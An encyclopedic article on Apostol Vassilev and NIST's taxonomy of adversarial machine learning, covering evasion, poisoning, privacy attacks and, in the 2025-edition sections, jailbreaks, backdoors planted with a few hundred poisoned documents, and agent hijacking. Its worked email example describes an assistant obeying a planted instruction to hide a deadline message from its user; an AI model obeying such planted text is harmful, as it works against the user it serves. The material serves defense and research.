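# Apostol Vassilev and NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning

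## Vassilev, NIST and the need for a common vocabulary, 2019 to 2023

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Apostol Vassilev, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the first author of the two finished editions of NIST AI 100-2, a report that sorts these attacks into named classes and describes what defenders can do about each. He has also spoken publicly about how little the defenses guarantee. NIST acknowledged in its news release on the January 2024 edition that they were "incomplete at best", and in 2026 Vassilev published a paper on the mathematical limits of AI security. The report began as a more modest effort to get the people who build AI systems and the people who secure computers to use the same words for the same things.

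### From numerical mathematics to AI security

Vassilev, a research supervisor in NIST's Computer Security Division, worked in other fields before AI. He holds a doctorate in mathematics from Texas A&M University, according to a speaker biography, AI Data & Analytics Network's *Apostol Vassilev*. His staff page, NIST's *Apostol Vassilev (Fed)* (2019), lists his papers from the 1990s, which are about numerical methods for solving large systems of equations. He later received patents, some on computer models of geological faults and one on passing trust from a security device to a program on the host computer.

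Vassilev's early work at NIST was on cryptography. NIST's *Search Publications by* page for him lists work on automated testing of cryptographic products in 2018, and then on threshold schemes, which split a cryptographic operation among several parties so that none holds the whole secret. The first machine learning entry, from 2019, is about a neural network that judges the sentiment of a text. In March 2022 he co-wrote NIST's report on bias in AI. That October he published an article on poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model's training data, with his NIST colleague Anoop Singhal and Alina Oprea, a professor at Northeastern University. Oprea became his main collaborator on the taxonomy, and by June 2026 NIST also listed her as staff. Vassilev has also continued to work on self-driving cars, including a September 2026 paper on how sensitive their perception systems are.

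NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the information security standards for federal civilian agencies. That role gives its publications authority, but AI 100-2 has no formal authority. Every version since 2023 includes a footnote stating that the guidance is voluntary, sets no legal standard and lacks the force of law. The report therefore matters only to the extent that other people adopt its terms.

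### The 2019 draft and its critics

NIST's first attempt at a common vocabulary was a draft numbered IR 8269, released in October 2019. Elham Tabassi of NIST wrote it with four researchers from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Vassilev was not a co-author. In *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) arranged terms from more than a dozen academic surveys under attacks, defenses and consequences. These headings match the threats, vulnerabilities and impacts in NIST's existing guide to risk assessment. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated them because an attack's outcome also depends on the defense and may not be what the attacker wanted.

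Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a center at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) that the draft did not "integrate or deconflict" its terms with NIST's own glossary of computer security. SEI had already raised this problem with NIST in detail. Its *Comments on NIST IR 8269* pointed out that the draft used "attack" to mean a method, while security specialists also use the word for an actual assault on a system. The draft also had no entries for "security policy", the statement of what a given system must protect, or for the adversary's goals and objectives.

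Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on the owner's policy about what to protect, which a vocabulary built from research on algorithms leaves out. SEI's example was a model that counts the people in a video frame. One owner installs it at a door that opens with a badge and a PIN, and another uses it in a pharmacy to count the customers in line. If winter hats make the model miss people, someone in a hat can slip through the door behind a person with legitimate access, which is a security violation. In the pharmacy, the same error makes a staffing estimate wrong but doesn't violate security.

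SEI also found several definitions too narrow. For instance, the draft described poisoning as a way to increase the number of misclassified samples, which excludes attacks on systems that aren't classifiers.

NIST never finalized IR 8269. According to the project page of NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity center, staff were still reviewing the comments in December 2020. NIST withdrew the draft on March 8, 2023, the day it published a replacement.

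### The March 2023 draft and the later editions

The replacement was the first public draft of AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). Oprea and Vassilev said they had contributed equally and listed their names alphabetically. They dropped the three headings of 2019 and classified each attack along four dimensions: the learning method and stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, and knowledge.

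The attacker's goals, which SEI had listed as missing, were now one of the main divisions. SEI may have had some influence, since Oprea and Vassilev thank it for comments, along with the National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's federal information security office and Google. But the academic surveys had sorted attacks by goal too, and the idea could as easily have come from them. SEI had also wanted the taxonomy to cover the whole deployed system, including the sensors that collect data and the tools that monitor performance, but Oprea and Vassilev kept to attacks on the model through its public interface and put attacks on the surrounding platform out of scope. Vassilev still drew roughly this line two years later in slides for a forum, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025). The slides separated adversarial risk from "inherent" risk, such as hallucinations and flaws in the underlying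 platform, and left inherent risk to other standards.

NIST accepted comments on the draft for more than six months, until the end of September 2023. Oprea and Vassilev asked readers about new attacks, mitigations likely to last, and terms that still needed a standard meaning. That year, Vassilev discussed the reasons for the project on *The Evolved Adversarial ML Landscape*, an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast, produced by the security company Protect AI. According to the episode notes, which agree with the draft's abstract, the purpose was to define terms and concepts that would help industry write further standards and guides. Vassilev also talked about prompt injection and the scale of defense that new AI infrastructure needs, and he invited outsiders to contribute.

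Two finished editions followed:

- January 2024: Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with authors from NIST, Northeastern University and the AI security company Robust Intelligence.
- March 2025: Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with authors from NIST, Northeastern, Cisco, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute.

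Vassilev is listed first in both, but each carries a note that the authors contributed equally, so the order is not evidence that he did most of the work.

### The five axes

The 2024 edition added a fifth dimension, the type of AI system, and the 2025 edition kept it. To see how the scheme works, suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car's camera system classifies it as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues count this kind of error among the well-known failures of computer vision.

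The two types of system are predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The car's sign reader is predictive because it takes in a picture and returns a label.

**Stage of the life cycle.** A model learns during training. In the most familiar form, developers supply examples labeled with the right answers, such as thousands of photographs of road signs labeled with the signs' names. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model's answers come close to the right ones. During deployment, people use the trained model on new, unlabeled inputs. Poisoning attacks happen during training, while evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, happen during deployment. The car's model learned from sound data and the stickers were added later, so this is an evasion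 attack.

**The attacker's goal.** An attack on availability stops other users from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system perform against its purpose and produce the output that the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, either about the training data or about the model itself. The stickers attack integrity: the car still gets a prompt answer and no information leaks, but the answer is wrong in the way the attacker chose. (For generative AI there is a further goal, getting past an owner's limits on use.)

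The taxonomy uses "privacy" where security specialists would expect "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that researchers in adversarial machine learning use "privacy" for both the theft of a model's parameters and the exposure of its training data. The mismatch that concerned SEI in 2019 remains, though readers now have an explanation for at least this term.

**The attacker's capabilities.** For predictive AI the taxonomy has six:

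| Capability | What it means | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or changes some training examples | Data poisoning |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model | Evasion, backdoor attacks |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot change the labels on training examples | "Clean-label" poisoning |
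| Source code control | The attacker modifies the learning algorithm or its software libraries | Backdoor attacks, especially when the owner outsources training |
| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the model's predictions | Black-box evasion, many privacy attacks |

Label limit differs from the rest of the list because it restricts the attacker. An attacker using the stickers needs only testing data control. That term can mislead newcomers, because "testing data" here includes anything a deployed model receives, even a real sign at a junction.

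**The attacker's knowledge.** In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test how a defense holds up in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as any other user. Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks the most practical. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

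Looking at the stop sign doesn't reveal how much the attacker knew about the car's model. If the attacker had a copy of the model and used it to compute the pattern of stickers, the attack was white-box. If the attacker only tried patterns and watched how the system responded, it was black-box. The stage of the attack can be just as hard to determine. If someone had slipped mislabeled pictures of stickered stop signs into the training data months before, the sticker would be the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the trigger is present. The attacker would then have needed control of training data as well as testing data. A defender who inspects only the sign cannot tell whether the training data was altered, but the remedy depends on it, since a backdoor is already part of the model.

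None of the taxonomy's five axes measures how much an attack matters. Spring and colleagues observed that machine learning systems had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs until there were self-driving cars. Yet the taxonomy would classify a stickered sign that fools a program for sorting holiday photos the same way as one that fools a car. Vassilev and colleagues leave judgments of importance to whoever runs the system, because they think acceptable risk depends too much on the application. This is defensible, but it leaves readers to solve SEI's hat problem themselves.

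### Outside use and criticism

There is some evidence that others have adopted the taxonomy, but it is fairly thin. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a catalogue of AI policies that includes an entry on the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). A national contact point submitted the entry, which shows little more than that a government thought the work worth listing. The UK AI Security Institute lists *Adversarial machine learning* among its own research, as expected, since a member of its staff is an author. According to an anonymous wiki entry, *Apostol Vassilev*, NIST's guidance on secure development of generative AI, SP 800-218A, cites the taxonomy throughout. The same entry names Vassilev as a co-author of that guidance, so even if the entry is right, this is largely NIST citing its own work.

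Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) made the most substantial outside use of NIST's taxonomy, and the most detailed criticism of it, in *Securing AI Systems*, which extended a guide that the Japan AI Safety Institute had published for security staff without specialist knowledge of AI. They drew heavily on the literature NIST had collected and matched their own list of attacks to NIST's identification numbers. But they called NIST's approach "thorough yet duplicative" and declined to adopt its structure. NIST divides attacks first by type of system and then by goal, so a technique that serves several goals is listed more than once. Model poisoning has three numbers. Indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads, has a different number from "misaligned outputs", although Kiribuchi and colleagues regard the two as the same attack seen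 from different objectives.

Their alternative has eleven attack types, defined by technique alone. They merge five of NIST's entries for poisoned data into one, and link each type to its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional security terms. They also add attacks they found missing from NIST's report, including adversarial fine-tuning, in which the attacker further trains a finished model for a harmful purpose.

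Some of the duplication results from NIST's reasonable choice to index attacks by goal. An operator who wants to know everything that could take a service offline can find those techniques together under availability, but would have to read all of a list organized by technique. The numbering is harder to defend. In the 2025 index, prompt injection keeps one number under four different goals, while model poisoning has a different number under each of availability, integrity and supply chain attacks, so a reader cannot know whether two numbers mean two attacks. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the edition by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on one page of that index, to be corrected in a future revision.

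## The January 2024 edition and the warning that no defense is foolproof

NIST published the first finished edition of AI 100-2 on January 4, 2024, and Vassilev warned in the news release about companies that oversell AI security. He said that securing AI algorithms involves unsolved theoretical problems, and added, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil." He also said the available defenses lacked "robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks" and asked other researchers to come up with better ones.

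The more widely repeated phrase, "no foolproof defense", comes from the unsigned text of the release, not from Vassilev. NIST used it again in a short notice that also said there was "no silver bullet". In the report, Vassilev and colleagues use "foolproof" about hostile prompts to language models, a much narrower subject. The press office's claim is also weaker, since no lock or firewall is foolproof either. Vassilev complained that defenses lacked guarantees, which a reader can check for each kind of attack.

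The press mostly repeated the simpler message. iTnews' *AI isn't secure, says America's NIST* treated the release as advice to distrust vendors. SecurityWeek's *NIST: No Silver Bullet Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* quoted a security engineer who called the report the best AI security publication he had seen, but the article swapped the definitions of predictive and generative AI. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison objected that the report wrongly classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Willison (2024) also described the report as mostly about language models, although its section on predictive AI, which contains most of the evidence for Vassilev's warning, is about twice as long as the one on generative AI.

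### Evasion

Evasion attacks work because many small changes add up. A simple model might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and add the results, with a positive total meaning "stop sign". An attacker lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each input with a negative weight by 0.02. The total falls by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.0. A total of 0.8 would become −0.2, changing the label, though no input moved by more than 0.02. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.03, which is why a model can cope well with noise and still fail under attack.

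Neural networks are not linear, but an attacker who has the model can compute how to change an input to increase the error fastest. Two research groups discovered this independently in 2013. An attacker without the model can train a substitute and attack that instead, since the same altered inputs often fool both. The attacker can also query the real model repeatedly, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

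Real attackers often fool models without using mathematics. NIST (2025), the later edition of the taxonomy, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. In another case, prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past a face recognition service.

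**Adversarial training.** In slides from March 2024, Vassilev called this the most robust approach known so far. For each training example, the algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed example. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

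where x is the input, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, ε the largest change allowed and L the error. The inner search is only approximate, so a model that resists the changes found in training may still fail against a better search. Vassilev added that for cars the method is reactive, because nobody knows all the dangerous road conditions in advance and developers feed data from accidents into the next model.

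Researchers have repeatedly overestimated defenses of this empirical kind. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, they and Anish Athalye broke seven defenses that hid the information attackers use to compute their changes, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more. These attacks were adaptive, meaning they were designed with knowledge of the defense, while the defenses' inventors had often tested only against weaker attacks. Tramèr also showed that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

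Testing has become stricter since those reviews. The public leaderboard RobustBench runs a standard set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model it lists. Its most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 of 255 levels. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a best result of 75.28% correct under attack and 93.6% on unaltered photographs. That model uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations of an adversarially trained network's internal features around their average. But *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first, and *Auto-ART* (2026) calls a model that scores 70.69% state of the art. By any of these accounts, barely visible changes can still fool the best models on about a quarter or more of the photographs.

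A perfect score may be impossible for people as well as models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed a few people and GPT-4 the 2,629 test images that its best model got wrong under attack. Their accuracy averaged 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and the researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid. They estimated human accuracy on the attacked test set at about 90%, close to the limit they predicted for ever larger models. The study was small, but it suggests that the best model, which is about 25 points below a perfect score, is only about 15 points below a realistic ceiling.

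Any measured robustness score is an upper limit, because it counts only the failures that the tested attacks found. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared two attacks that change only a few pixels, a new one and a strong earlier one. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack broke 455 images that the old one missed, and the old one broke 263 that the new one missed. Either attack alone would have made the models look safer than they were. *Auto-ART* likewise reports that testing models against several kinds of change exposes failures that testing with only one kind misses.

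**Randomized smoothing.** This defense comes with a proof. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB. Then no change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.64. Here "length" means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The change in the linear example, 0.02 on each of 1,000 inputs, has a length of about 0.63, so this guarantee would just cover it.

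It would not cover much more. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and if an attacker changes each by 8/255, as the RobustBench test allows, the overall change has a length of about 1.74. A sticker that turns 100 of those numbers from 0 to 1 makes a change of length 10. The guarantee also does not establish that the original answer was right. It rests on estimated probabilities, so the defender has to run the model many times on each input to be confident in it. Vassilev and colleagues note that smoothing usually certifies only some of the test inputs. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognize.

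### Poisoning

An attacker who can reach the training data doesn't need to alter inputs later. Availability poisoning is meant to ruin the model for everyone. One early attack trained spam filters on spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail, so the filters began to block legitimate messages. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for only a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes the model respond to a trigger. The first published backdoor attack, in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The model learned to connect the patch with the new label and misclassified any image that had the patch.

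Availability attacks tend to be noticeable because accuracy drops for everyone. To stop them before deployment, defenders use data sanitization, the removal of suspicious examples from the training set. One early method trains the model with and without a given example and discards the example if it lowers accuracy. Other methods look for outliers or unusual clusters.

These methods guarantee nothing. They work best when the attacker has poisoned a lot of the data, and less well when the attacker poisons a little and makes it look ordinary. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which two well-known sanitization methods failed against backdoors in malware classifiers, where the attacker had left the labels correct. They also cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, if every training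 photograph with a certain sticker has the label "speed limit", the sticker predicts that label well, and the algorithm cannot detect that somebody planted it.

As with evasion, some defenses against poisoning come with proofs. NIST's 2025 edition lists several that split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and have the models vote. Suppose there are 100 models and the vote on some input is 70 to 30. One poisoned example can be in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, and an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned examples to produce a tie. But each model is trained on only a hundredth of the data, which tends to make it less accurate. And Oprea said in the 2024 release that an attacker can mount a poisoning attack with "a few dozen training samples", which would be more than this guarantee covers.

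Oprea also said that most attacks in the report were "fairly easy to mount". The 2025 edition, which she co-wrote, describes poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Both statements can be true, since a few dozen poisoned examples are easy to make but may be hard to get into the training data. The news release did not mention this difficulty.

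In the documented cases, owners let their systems keep learning from material that outsiders supplied. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and users corrupted it so quickly that the company took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter. Someone also submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which caused the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to misclassify that family. Reviewing new data before retraining and recording its source makes such attacks much harder, even without a mathematical guarantee.

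### Privacy

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It relies on models' tendency to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses "yes" if it is below the average error on training examples. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, a correct "yes" reveals a diagnosis. More elaborate attacks train many imitation models, some with the record and some without, to learn how the two groups differ.

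The best defense is differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen noise so that no single record can affect the result much. It is the strongest guarantee in this part of the taxonomy. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the randomized training procedure. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

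A common variant adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, to allow for rare failures.

How much this protects anyone depends on ε. With ε = 1, including a person's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. An attacker who starts with even odds that the person is in the data can become at most 73% sure. The 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61, according to Vassilev and colleagues. At that value the factor is about 328 million, and the limit on the attacker's certainty is almost 100%.

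The formula gives a worst case, and the Census may have exposed people far less than that. Organizations choose large values of ε because smaller ones require more noise, which makes the results less useful. Vassilev and colleagues recommend privacy auditing, which means attacking one's own system to check how well it protects people. This is sensible, but at ε = 19.61 almost all of the assurance comes from the audit rather than the theorem.

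Differential privacy also gives some protection against poisoning, since it limits the influence of any one training example. One example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, but for k examples the limit rises to e^(kε). At ε = 1, 24 poisoned examples raise it to about 26 billion, which is too high to offer any practical protection.

Differential privacy does not protect the model itself. In a model extraction attack, someone sends many queries to a commercial model and uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well. Differential privacy hides what any one person contributed, but the copy reproduces what the model learned from everybody, which a useful model has to reveal in its answers. For the same reason, it does not stop attackers from learning general facts about the training data, such as the share of people in it with a sensitive trait.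 Owners can limit queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers get around both measures.

Vassilev's remark about snake oil therefore needs some qualification. A company that promises differential privacy with a small ε is offering a real protection, as long as it doesn't claim that this protects the model.

### Accuracy, proofs and the cost of verification

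Vassilev and colleagues give two general reasons why defenses fall short. One is that making a model more robust makes it less accurate, a trade-off they call inherent. Bunzel measured this loss of accuracy by comparing 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, models defended against slight changes to every color value were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no figure for the exact one was available.

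In two cases the robust model was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by about 0.4 points. So in these results robustness usually lowers accuracy, but not always. The owner of the badge-controlled door might accept such a loss, but the pharmacy in SEI's example has little reason to, because it only wants to count customers.

The other reason is that machine learning lacks security proofs like those in cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues write that modern cryptography relies on algorithms that are secure "in an information-theoretic sense", meaning that even unlimited computing power would not break them. This is wrong for most everyday encryption, which depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be.

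Cryptographers can define exactly what counts as a break, and can often prove that breaking a system would require solving a hard mathematical problem. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a change to a picture that a person would overlook. Randomized smoothing and differential privacy have proofs because each replaces a vague goal with an exact one. Randomized smoothing covers changes to an input within a set distance, and differential privacy limits how much the output can reveal about a single record. Their guarantees don't cover concerns the system's owner has beyond those exact goals.

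By March 2024 Vassilev was making a stronger claim, writing in his slides that impossibility results had made the security problem "intractable in the existing AI paradigm". The results in the January report are narrower. One shows that no detector can reliably identify unfamiliar inputs when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Vassilev published his own general argument, about guardrails, only in 2026, as NIST reported.

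Formal verification could in principle provide the missing proofs. It tries to prove mathematically that no change to an input within a given limit alters a network's answer. This is hard because many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and 300 such units have about 10^90 possible combinations. Good tools avoid checking each combination, but Vassilev and colleagues found in 2024 that the methods did not scale to large models and supported only some of the operations that networks use. They added that high costs had kept formal methods from wide use even in ordinary software, except where regulations required them.

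That last point is now out of date. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

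These proofs cover conventional programs, however, and are not evidence that large neural networks have become easy to verify. Even if they do, someone must first decide what to prove. For a software library, a useful property can be as simple as never writing outside its own memory. But to prove that a car will recognize a stop sign with stickers on it, engineers would need a mathematical description of every stickered sign that a human driver would still obey.

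## The March 2025 edition: chatbots, agents and the supply chain

NIST released the second finished edition on March 24, 2025. In slides from that spring, Vassilev grouped the changes under two headings, a numbered index of attacks and the part on generative AI. Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute had joined as authors. Both government institutes test advanced models, and Hamin and Davies later worked on some of the measurements described below.

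### From "abuse" to "misuse enablement"

In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues added "abuse" to availability, integrity and privacy as a fourth goal of attacks on generative AI. They defined it as repurposing a system to achieve the attacker's own objectives, such as producing hate speech or malicious code. Almost any attack fits that definition. In one of their examples, researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, which is a wrong answer. They listed wrong summaries of documents under both integrity and abuse.

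The 2025 edition replaces "abuse" with "misuse enablement". Vassilev and colleagues define this as deliberately getting around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, such as training that makes a model refuse certain requests. The definition depends on the owner's rules, not on how bad the output is. If an owner allows a chatbot to write mock phishing emails for staff training, a user who asks for one isn't attacking it. The definition partly addresses SEI's complaint about security policy.

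The edition also renames attacks by a system's own user from "direct prompt injection" to "direct prompting attacks". It now defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get past restrictions on output. The new wording mostly addresses Willison's objection about jailbreaks, but the index still lists the whole class as "Prompt Injection".

Vassilev hoped that companies would use the index to build products that check compliance. Such a product would miss some attacks, including adversarial fine-tuning. Kiribuchi and colleagues found this attack missing, but Vassilev and colleagues do mention it, as "fine-tuning circumvention", without giving it a number.

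### Instructions and data in one channel

Many attacks on chatbots and agents exploit one weakness, which both editions compare to SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

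A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and has to infer which parts to follow. This matters most for agents, systems that let a model act through tools such as email or a web browser.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example with an email assistant:

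1. A user asks the assistant to check for urgent messages.
2. The assistant fetches the inbox. One message is about a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing, but its sender has planted an instruction to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary.
3. The software adds both messages to the model's input, after the user's request.
4. The model follows the planted instruction and marks the deadline message as read.
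5. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

This is an indirect prompt injection, and the victim is the user. The attacker never used the assistant and needed only what the taxonomy calls resource control, the ability to change material that the model will read. The attacker's goal was to violate integrity, because the attack made the assistant work against its purpose. If the planted text had made the assistant forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the goal would have been to compromise privacy.

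In a direct prompting attack, the user is the attacker and needs only ordinary access to the system. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what they wanted, and any harm falls on the owner or on other people. The goal of a jailbreak is misuse enablement, but users can also attack privacy, for instance by extracting the developer's confidential instructions.

Vassilev and colleagues trace manual jailbreaks to two general causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can exploit the conflict between these aims. The second is that the model can process kinds of requests that its safety training did not teach it to refuse.

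### Poisoned data and poisoned models

A developer can also acquire a compromised model before anyone uses it. Large models learn from text collected across the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of such text. Publishers often distribute datasets as lists of web addresses. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content.

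Publishers can guard against this by listing each address with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the content does. Anyone who downloads the page can then check that it hasn't changed. The check does not help if the page was already poisoned when the publisher listed it, and the 2024 edition warned that the method may not scale to some of the largest datasets.

That edition also reported that poisoning 0.001% of a web-scale dataset could be enough to cause targeted failures. In a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, that would be 110 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that attackers may need far less. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document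 contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish.

With 250 planted documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were as vulnerable as the smallest, even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. An attacker's task gets easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to plant the same number of documents.

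Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison the largest commercial models, which have many times more than 13 billion parameters, or to plant a hidden behavior more complicated than producing gibberish.

Such a backdoor might also not last until release. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and safety training, but the attacker in those experiments controlled the model itself. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived safety training, and they call earlier findings on this question inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The evidence for durable backdoors is therefore stronger for models downloaded from an untrusted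 source than for models trained on poisoned web data.

A second risk of downloaded models is that some common file formats allow a model file to run hidden code when someone opens it. The 2024 edition had a section on this, but the 2025 edition leaves it out and covers only attacks that exploit how models learn from data. In his slides, Vassilev still warned about the risk and recommended scanning downloaded models, but he also called a model's weights, its internal numbers, "meaningless to scan". The two statements are compatible because a scanner can find malicious code in a file but cannot detect a backdoor in billions of numbers.

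Testing the model's behavior has limits too, since the tester doesn't know the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a study of quantization, a common way of shrinking a model by rounding its numbers. An attacker can build a model that behaves well at full size and becomes harmful once the user shrinks it.

### Defenses from training to monitoring

The 2025 edition sorts defenses against prompting attacks by the stage at which developers apply them.

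During training, developers can teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to rank its sources, so that the developer's instructions outweigh the user's and both outweigh text from a web page. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat one attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one person in their data. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios.

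Testing a model before release shows how well it resists the attacks the testers tried. Vassilev and colleagues caution that such testing may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck would find, and that the results can become outdated as attacks improve.

Once the system is in use, its operator can put tags around untrusted text, paraphrase it before the model reads it, or use a second model to detect attacks. The second model can also be attacked, and it may fail on the same inputs as the first. Another method, inspired by randomized smoothing, runs the model on several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. This multiplies the computation needed and can make the answers worse.

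Monitoring lets the operator spot attacks and ban the people responsible. This works better against direct attacks than indirect ones. In the email example, the logs would show the assistant misbehaving in the victim's account, and the attacker may not have an account to ban.

### Measured attacks on agents

Tests since 2025 indicate how well these defenses work in practice. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes one of the first, which its staff ran on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in October 2024. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing ordinary tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with the UK institute to develop attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back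 for testing.

The staff also repeated the attacks, since a model can respond differently to the same input. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. So repeating an attack helps the attacker, but some attacks seem to fail nearly every time.

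Public competitions test more models and draw on more attackers. In spring 2025, Zou, Lin and colleagues challenged people to make agents built on 22 models break their rules. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran the contest with the UK institute, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. The organizers then turned the contest data into a benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates near 100% against every agent tested.

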